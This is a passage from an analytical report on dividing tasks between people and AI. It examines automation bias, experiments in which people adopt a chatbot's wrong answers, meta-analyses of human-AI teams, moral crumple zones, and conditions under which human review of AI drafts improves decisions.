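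These surveys mainly asked people about delegating their own tasks. A personnel manager can say whether she would like AI to handle dismissals, but nobody asked the employees who might lose their jobs. A company can use these preferences to learn which tasks its staff would gladly give up, but not to decide how much weight to give a mistaken dismissal.

### Which methods have been tested

Very few of these methods have evidence that they improve results. One exception is the method in *Prescribing Partnership* (Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026), which divides work between AI and specialists according to how uncertain the AI is and how critical the task is. In a test on clinical coding, the work of assigning standard codes to medical records, the F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.82 and the specialists' effort fell by 45%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more of the right codes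 and assigns fewer wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but clinical coding has reference answers that let an expert count the errors, so the test offers little guidance on tasks without them, such as writing advertisements or deciding on dismissals.

Bara illustrates HAIF with an invented software team and leaves field trials to future work. The cycle counts and sampling rates are his own reasoned estimates. Even the invented team departs from his table, placing its user documentation at Tier 2 although its ratings call for Tier 1. Tomašev and colleagues also offer a proposal. MIT CISR based its grid on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, so the grid reflects how executives at some large firms already think. One New Zealand says an agent cut the time needed to define marketing campaign audiences by 60%, but this is evidence about the agent, not the grid.

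Huang and colleagues had two people independently code 20 invented accounting cases to test whether their categories could be applied consistently. The coders agreed on the stage in all 20 cases and on the type of demand in 18, but both found only 12 clearly information-intensive or evaluative. The rest were mixed or unresolved, even though the cases were written for the exercise, and real work is unlikely to be easier to classify. The researchers call their allocation of work between people and AI an untested hypothesis, apart from the requirement that a person signs. They treat that requirement as a design constraint and do not claim that a human signatory makes the results more accurate.

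There is evidence against the assumption, made by many of these methods, that adding a person makes a doubtful task safer. Afroogh and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them helped when the person was better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. It made decisions worse but tended to improve content creation. The experiments involved older systems, but they suggest that a full review at Tier 2 could make some results worse, so a company ought to measure the review's effect.

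### Fixed lists and changing records

A common objection to all these methods is that AI changes too fast for them. Fitts's list of what people and machines each do better had lost much public support by 2015, and a list drawn up in early 2025 would already be badly out of date. Bara replies that HAIF gives teams a way to gather evidence and adjust the tiers, rather than a list of tasks AI can do. When a model improves, its record on a task improves and the task moves up.

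This is a good answer for the phone company's upgrades, but the record may lag far behind the technology. Going from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 16 cycles, or 32 weeks for a team working in two-week cycles. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of software task that AI can complete would roughly quadruple in that time. The team may also have switched to a different model since the record was built. Bara does not say whether a new version of a model must start again as unproven, whereas Huang and colleagues require a new test for each version.

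A company can shorten the delay if it keeps old cases. It could run a new model on last year's twelve reconciliations in an afternoon and compare the results with the accounts its auditors approved. This method requires tasks with right answers, so it would not work for advertisements. It also gives no warning of new kinds of error, so a company would still want to introduce the new version gradually.

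The criteria may need revising too. Singapore calls its framework a living document and published a new version in May 2026, four months after the first. IMDA drew on comments from more than 60 companies and added system complexity and the use of other firms' products to the factors organisations should consider when assessing risk.

HAIF works like a fixed list for unstructured or hard-to-verify tasks such as the dismissal. Its restriction on them does not depend on the AI's record, so no run of good recommendations could lift it. That may be the right policy for dismissals. Bara's reason for it is that an error would be serious and hard to detect, but the staff representative might want to keep AI out because she thinks a person should decide whether to dismiss a colleague.

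## Whether human approval supplies the missing judgement

Many methods for sorting tasks have a middle group in which AI prepares a decision and a person confirms it. HAIF's Tier 2 and the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot both work this way. The arrangement adds judgement only if the person considers the case and would sometimes, for good reasons, decide differently from the AI.

Suppose a city receives 200 applications a day for disabled parking permits. Applicants qualify if walking causes them "severe difficulty", a standard rather than a rule. A language model reads each file, including the doctor's letter, and drafts an approval or a refusal. One official must confirm every draft. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each file.

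### Puzzles with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School tested how readily people adopt an AI's wrong answer. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost €11 together, and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

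In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

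In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, participants consulted a chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without, although about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer without checking it "cognitive surrender".

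The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happened. Most people working alone also got the puzzles wrong, so some participants may have made the same mistake as the chatbot on their own. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the chatbot's influence.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who used the chatbot regularly and received a wrong answer solved 12% of these puzzles under the time limit and 20% without it.

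In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without payment or feedback rejected 20%. Even so, the paid group solved only 46% of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, compared with 64% of those they had to solve without it. Everyone who was paid also got feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

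Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. The participants were students solving puzzles that each had a right answer, not officials making decisions. The puzzles therefore test whether people check a result, which an official has to do before she can judge anything.

### People and AI against the better of the two

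*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Afroogh and colleagues cite, is a broader benchmark. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

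| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, participants chose among fixed options, as the permit official does. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to be sure that combining people and AI helped there. But the effect of combining them differed between the two kinds of task by a statistically significant amount.

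One set of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own opinion.

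A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations studied, so the results are directly relevant to human approval. But most of the systems were simple classifiers, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the averages may not describe work with current models.

### What the official's review does to the error rate

Suppose 10 of the day's 200 permit drafts are wrong. The official can correct these, but she can also overrule some of the 190 that are right. In the first Wharton experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. With payment and feedback, the figures were 42.3% and 7.8%. If she behaved in the same way, the results would be:

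| Arrangement | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Review, rates from the first experiment | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| Review, rates with payment and feedback | 4 | 15 | 21 |

Her review would double the number of errors, because correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones. At the rates from the first experiment, it would help only if more than about 27% of the drafts were wrong.

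These rates come from puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong half the time. An official who nearly always sees good drafts would probably overrule good ones less often, but she might also miss more of the bad ones. People did overrule an accurate system in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), where participants judged whether statements were truthful, with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time and would have done much better by always following the advice.

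### Results with stronger models

Language models have not removed the problem. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of the doctors who could use it evidently missed useful information it could have provided.

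*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of whether flawed AI advice misleads doctors trained to use AI. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower after adjustment, so the training did not fully protect them.

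*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. It compared the most common answer from three people with the answer of a recent model, Anthropic's Sonnet. The people were right in 62.5% of cases and Sonnet in 65.3%, but the two often made mistakes on different cases. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have been right 78% of the time.

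This advantage was smaller when people had help from the AI. In one arrangement, Sonnet offered three possible answers, each with a short reason. On questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so an organisation that measured only the average would not have noticed that its reviewers were correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that their design does not prove that the help caused these differences.

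Independent human answers may also be growing less useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining human and AI answers improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause: following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The permit official makes the first error if she confirms a refusal that the doctor's letter contradicts. She makes the second if the letter is missing a page and she doesn't ask for it because the draft doesn't mention the gap.

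A study of 27 radiologists measured the first kind. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
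| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. A better system can also make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less closely and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect system. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title persisted even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. For the official, saying "I don't know" would mean asking the applicant for more evidence.

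Speed and volume make checking harder, even for a willing reviewer. The doctors in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each written case. At that pace, the permit official would get through about 53 of her 200 files. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so she is likely to check the long and complicated files least. The Straits Times cites an eight-month study of a US technology company, where generative AI greatly increased output but also led to mental fatigue and worse decisions. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which adds work for the people with the least attention to spare.

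The effects of lost practice take longer to appear. An official who only confirms drafts may never learn what a vague medical letter usually leaves out, as she would by deciding applications herself. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of doctors performing endoscopies, which suggests that regular use of AI can erode their ability to find abnormalities without it. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, and airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep the skill.

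Fluent text removes some of the usual signs of weak work. A confused official used to write a confused refusal, and her supervisor would look at the file again, but a language model's refusal reads well whether or not the decision is sound. There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions that consisted only of a category, so automation bias does not depend on good prose.

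Shi and colleagues found weak evidence that persuasive reasons sway people's choices. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other two answers was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of spotting dishonest answers and 16% in a test about values. They saw the answers in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have convinced them, or they may have been prone to the same mistake as the model.

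### The moral crumple zone

An official who signs off on a wrong refusal may take the blame for a system she could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by letting the blame fall on the operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it contained too much water. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the one the operators relied on misled them. The managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed "human error", a phrase that referred to the operators' errors and not those of the managers or designers.

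In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been looking down shortly before the crash. But people are bad at the job she was given, which was to watch a car that rarely needed intervention and react within seconds when it did.

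The human operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. Its operators could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the overdoses to the machine before the story became public. Elish thinks a crumple zone is more likely to form after a dramatic accident, when the public wants an explanation before anyone has investigated.

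This weakens accountability as a criterion for sorting tasks. If a signature were enough, an office could hand any decision to AI by paying somebody to sign. The criterion is useful only if it requires that the person who answers for a decision could have found and prevented the error. With 200 files a day, the permit official could not have found an error that takes nine minutes to discover, but the manager who set her workload could have reduced it. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court also considered how strongly the banks relied on the score, not just who formally made the decision.

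Holding the official responsible for what she signs could make her more careful. Payment and feedback made the Wharton participants reject more wrong answers. But the threat of blame doesn't give her more time, and she may start confirming every draft because she can then say that she followed the system.

### When review works

An official can form her own view before she sees the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning, Chen and their colleagues, reports a test of a version of this with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% when the AI's opinion came second and 85% when it came first, against 75% with their usual resources. Both arrangements helped, but the trial gives no reason to prefer seeing the AI's answer second. The comparison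 may have mattered more than the order, because it showed clinicians which points to reconsider.

The official could also handle fewer and harder cases. With 40 files a day, she would have twelve minutes for each. Suppose those 40 contained 8 of the 10 wrong drafts. At the rejection rates from the Wharton experiment with payment and feedback, she would correct 3 wrong drafts and reject 2 correct ones, leaving 9 wrong decisions instead of the 21 she would leave by reviewing all 200. The extra time per file might reduce the errors further. Austria's right to a new human decision selects cases in a similar way, since only people who object get one.

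This depends on finding the right 40 files. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used people's answers for the fact-checking questions on which an AI was less confident, and the combination was significantly more accurate than the AI alone. Shi and colleagues had less success on a wider range of tasks, where they tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and help for the reviewers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the results were on average 0.3 points below the better of people and AI. An office would therefore have to test the selection on its own files and check a random sample of the files not selected.

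The information the official is shown also affects her judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the only help that significantly improved people's accuracy gave them search results and evidence. For a parking permit, the software could highlight the passages about walking in the doctor's letter and leave the official to reach her own conclusion. The highlighting could miss something relevant, so she would still need enough time to read the rest of the letter.

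Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case. With both this feedback and the AI's explanations, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by about 0.30 standard deviations, although this average is too uncertain to rule out no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences could explain the pattern, but it casts doubt on the common idea that people will catch an AI's mistakes as long as it explains itself.

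Permit officials seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. To tell them, the office could have two experienced colleagues decide a sample of files again without seeing the draft. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers succeed instead of assuming they do, and warns that compulsory oversight can give false assurance if reviewers cannot check properly.

Finally, the official needs the power to refuse. Australia's aged-care assessors could see that a result was implausible but could not change it. Less formal pressure can have the same effect, for instance if the software prompts her for a written reason only when she rejects a draft, not when she confirms one. An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no argues that organisations should have to document actual control, not just that a person was present. None of these experiments tested how much the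 power to refuse improves decisions, and the lie-detection result shows that people can use that power badly.

Accuracy figures can't show whether an official exercises judgement in borderline cases, where reasonable officials may disagree about what counts as "severe difficulty". The office could test this on closed files by preparing two well-argued drafts for each, one approving the permit and one refusing it, and giving them to different officials. If most officials confirm whichever draft they receive, they are following the draft rather than judging the case. If they reach the same decision with either draft, they are assessing the file themselves, though they may share a prejudice. If the officials are following the drafts, the office can give them fewer files, or it can admit that the decisions are automated, so that applicants get any notice and right to object that the law provides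 for such decisions.
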